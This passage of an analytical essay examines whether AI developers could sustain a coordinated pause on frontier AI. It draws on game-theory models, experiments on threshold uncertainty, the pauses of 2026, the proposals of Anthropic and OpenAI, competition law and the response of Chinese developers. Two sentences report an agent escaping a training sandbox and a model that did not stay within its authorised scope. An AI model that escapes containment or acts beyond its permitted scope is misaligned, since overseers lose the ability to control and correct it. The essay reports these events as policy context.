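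The leading companies might benefit from a pause. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, suggests that a pause could delay strict legislation, keep smaller competitors from catching up and give companies time to recover their spending. A developer for which G is zero or negative will join at any risk estimate above zero, so its rivals learn little about its actual estimate from its support.

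### Agreeing about the risk and still leaving

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' situation to a problem from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated.

Suppose developers A and B agree on every number. Both think the risk of catastrophe is 15 percentage points higher if neither pauses than if both do. Each would lose 20 units in a catastrophe and gain 1 unit if both continued. If only one continues, it adds 5 points of risk and gains 2 units from its lead, and the other loses 2 units.

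| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +1 |
| **A continues** | A +1, B −3 | A −2, B −2 |

If B pauses, A gets +1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −2 by continuing and −3 by pausing. A therefore continues in either case, as does B, and each gets −2 when both could have had 0 by pausing. More shared evidence could not solve this by making their estimates of r converge, because they already agree on r.

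The pause becomes stable if both developers believe that one continuing alone would add more than 10 points of risk. At 12 points, a developer that leaves first gets 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so neither wants to. But if one expects the other to leave, it will leave too, much as the developers in the email game continue because neither is sure enough that the other will pause.

Developers may give d a low value because they trust themselves. A reader of StanislavKrym's post guessed that Amodei would put the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if his own company reached superintelligence first. Whether or not the guess is right, a developer that thinks its own lead would add only one point of risk expects a payoff of 2 − 0.2 = +1.8 from leaving the pause. If every developer trusts itself and distrusts the rest, they can all agree a race is dangerous while each believes its own departure would be safe.

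Quick detection makes such a belief less important. Suppose a lead worth 2 units takes a year to build, but rivals notice a departure within a month and resume training. The leaver gains about 0.17 from its month's lead and is then in a race. A developer with r at 15% values that race at −2, so it stays in the pause, but one with r at 5.5% values it at only −0.1, so it still leaves. When rivals can see a departure at once, the staying condition comes close to the joining condition, and agreement about the risk can keep most developers in a pause.

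### When information makes a race more dangerous

Knowing more about one another's progress could also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus s. The team with the most progress wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

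A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds losing.

All teams know how much danger each choice creates, so their risk estimates never differ. The table gives the level of safety that the winner chooses in equilibrium, when no team could do better by changing its own choice. The last column shows the risk for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

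| What the teams know | Winner's safety with n teams (never above 1) | Risk of disaster in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | μ / (n × e) | 0% |
| Their own capability, c | c / (1 + (n − 1) × e) | 33% |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is the leader's lead over the next team | 42% |

The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice. The runner-up can overtake the leader by setting its safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it scores s × (1 − e). Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that sets its safety above that level would be overtaken. A leader that knows its lead is small therefore takes large risks.

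Adding teams makes things worse. With five teams in place of two, the risk in the first row rises from 0% to 60%.

But more information doesn't always raise the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the same formulas give 0%, 56% and 42%, so teams that already know their own strength become safer when they learn their rival's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat the effect of information on countries competing over a dangerous technology as dependent on the kind of race.

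The results matter for OpenAI's proposal that developers publish perplexity scores, which would show each company how far ahead or behind it was. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Δ is small. Publishing scores might then encourage the runner-up to hurry, unless the scores came with a limit that applied to everyone.

Evidence about danger has a different effect. The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous carelessness is, but real developers may not. A developer that learned it had underestimated the danger would have a reason to choose more safety at any given lead.

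### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Developers who agree that AI could become catastrophic still don't know how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to twenty chips to a common fund. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

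When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups usually cooperated and reached it. Once a group was on course for exactly 150, a player who kept back a €1 chip would save €0.95 but lose €15. Groups also cooperated when the loss from missing the threshold could be anything from €10 to €20, since even €10 was much more than the price of a chip.

It collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Above 100 chips, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who paid for it. With the €0.05 return, a chip that cost €1 was worth €0.20 to its owner and €2 to the whole group. The game was again a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gained if everyone paid but each player did better by keeping the money.

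Their follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of a critical level of uncertainty about the threshold. With the payoffs above, contributing a €1 chip returns at least €1 to its owner only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would raise that return from €0.20 to only €0.55, so players would still hold back their chips. At a range of 10 chips, the return would be €1.55.

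If developers respond in the same way, uncertainty about which model would cause a catastrophe matters more than disagreement about how bad it would be. Research might have to narrow that uncertainty a lot before it changed any company's behaviour, but it could then change every company's. The experiments also give reason to doubt pledges, because groups agreed on targets that their members then failed to meet. But the players were students with small sums at stake and identical payoffs, whereas developers differ in size, position and how dangerous they think AI is.

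### Pauses by single companies

The pauses since the summer of 2026 have not tested either condition, because each company stopped on its own. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week stop in August to the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August.

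In September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company said the halt came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

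OpenAI knew its own systems had faults, and it would have borne much of the damage if it had carried on. A company in that position can gain from a pause even if no rival joins. We can therefore infer little from the episode about a danger that one company cannot remove by stopping alone.

Rivals kept releasing models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the week of OpenAI's wider halt, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November, but it is a reposted commentary and therefore weak evidence for the number.

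Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. It could help developers trust one another's safety claims if auditors share their findings, but it does not reduce what a developer gains from being ahead.

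Anthropic's delay is the closest thing to a pause over a general danger. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted higher standards of alignment and of security for its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety-related teams and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

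Outsiders cannot confirm how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November start date. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, the newsletter's writer believes that Anthropic did delay something. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for the next stage. METR's staff inside the company may be able to settle this.

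The delay has not visibly hurt the company with investors. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled a six-week pause in pretraining during which other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the joining condition, such a pause has a small G but also a very small r.

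### The statements of 30 November

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed five principles for American law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that three would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two would set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and slow the most advanced AI development as a whole.

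The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Lifland estimates that if companies applied the longer period to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Applied the same way, the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks.

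Amodei's last principle would let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. This conditional pause would bind even companies that didn't want it.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not say what evidence would change that belief, and DuPont did not specify what evidence would trigger its pledge on CFCs either.

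Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

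The proposals differ mainly over who decides. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers, while Anthropic relies on the law. This difference matters for the staying condition because a fine or a forced shutdown reduces what a developer can gain by leaving, whereas an agreement without penalties doesn't. Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

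OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' safety standards also matters for the staying condition. A developer in that position can't tell whether a rival has left a pause, so it has reason to leave early itself.

Lifland objects that both would give researchers too little time. He thinks they need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, far longer than the American lead over China, and that making the risk very small therefore probably requires an international agreement. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as they can, which would also show China that they were serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

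David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, objects from the other side. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026). He argues that product liability should discipline AI companies. In August he had warned that an approval system would create queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026).

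After the November essay, Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* notes that leading models use about 10^27, 100 times as much. Sacks argued that the lower threshold would catch small companies that adapt open models, and said "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

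If Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, he has found a real fault, but Congress could fix it by raising the figure. A pause has to bind only the developers able to continue alone, which are the ones that use the most computation. His advice to slow down voluntarily conflicts with the staying condition, since a company that slows alone bears the whole burden while its rivals continue.

Sacks and Lifland also disagree about China. Sacks expects China to refuse the constraints and sees this as a reason not to adopt them, while Lifland thinks an American pause might change China's position. Evidence about how China responds to an American slowdown might settle this disagreement, but evidence about how dangerous models are would not.

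### Competition law

An agreement that met the staying condition might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a narrow class of agreements whatever the justification. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The more precisely rivals specify those terms, the more their pause resembles an agreement about when to bring products to market.

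Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

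Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needed no exemption, but also that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products.

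Safety work and pacing carry different legal risks, however. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Mondaq warns that this guidance may not cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly concludes that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

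American developers can therefore share evidence of danger with much less legal risk than they can agree on how to respond to it. If each then decides for itself, the pause will last only as long as every company is willing to continue it without a contract. A law requiring them all to slow down would avoid the legal problem, because they would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

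### Chinese developers

American law would not bind Chinese companies, which have shown little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in one month after Amodei's September call, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

Chinese officials recognise part of the danger. On 14 September a government standards body published a safety framework warning that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, which also worries Amodei. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that on the same day the state-owned China Daily called the American proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve dominance. The two countries may be closer on the danger than on the remedy. Chinese readers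 have some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei's September essay also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers.

Several Chinese companies are slowing down anyway, though not by choice. Since 19 November, an American rule has restricted overseas data centres that supply them with large amounts of advanced computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Tencent has also said its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

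These delays mean that American companies would lose less ground to Chinese rivals by pausing. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. Neither effect makes Chinese developers more worried about AI, and a company that has lost access to chips because of an American rule has no reason to stay slow if it finds others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, American companies' lead will shrink, leaving them less room to slow down.
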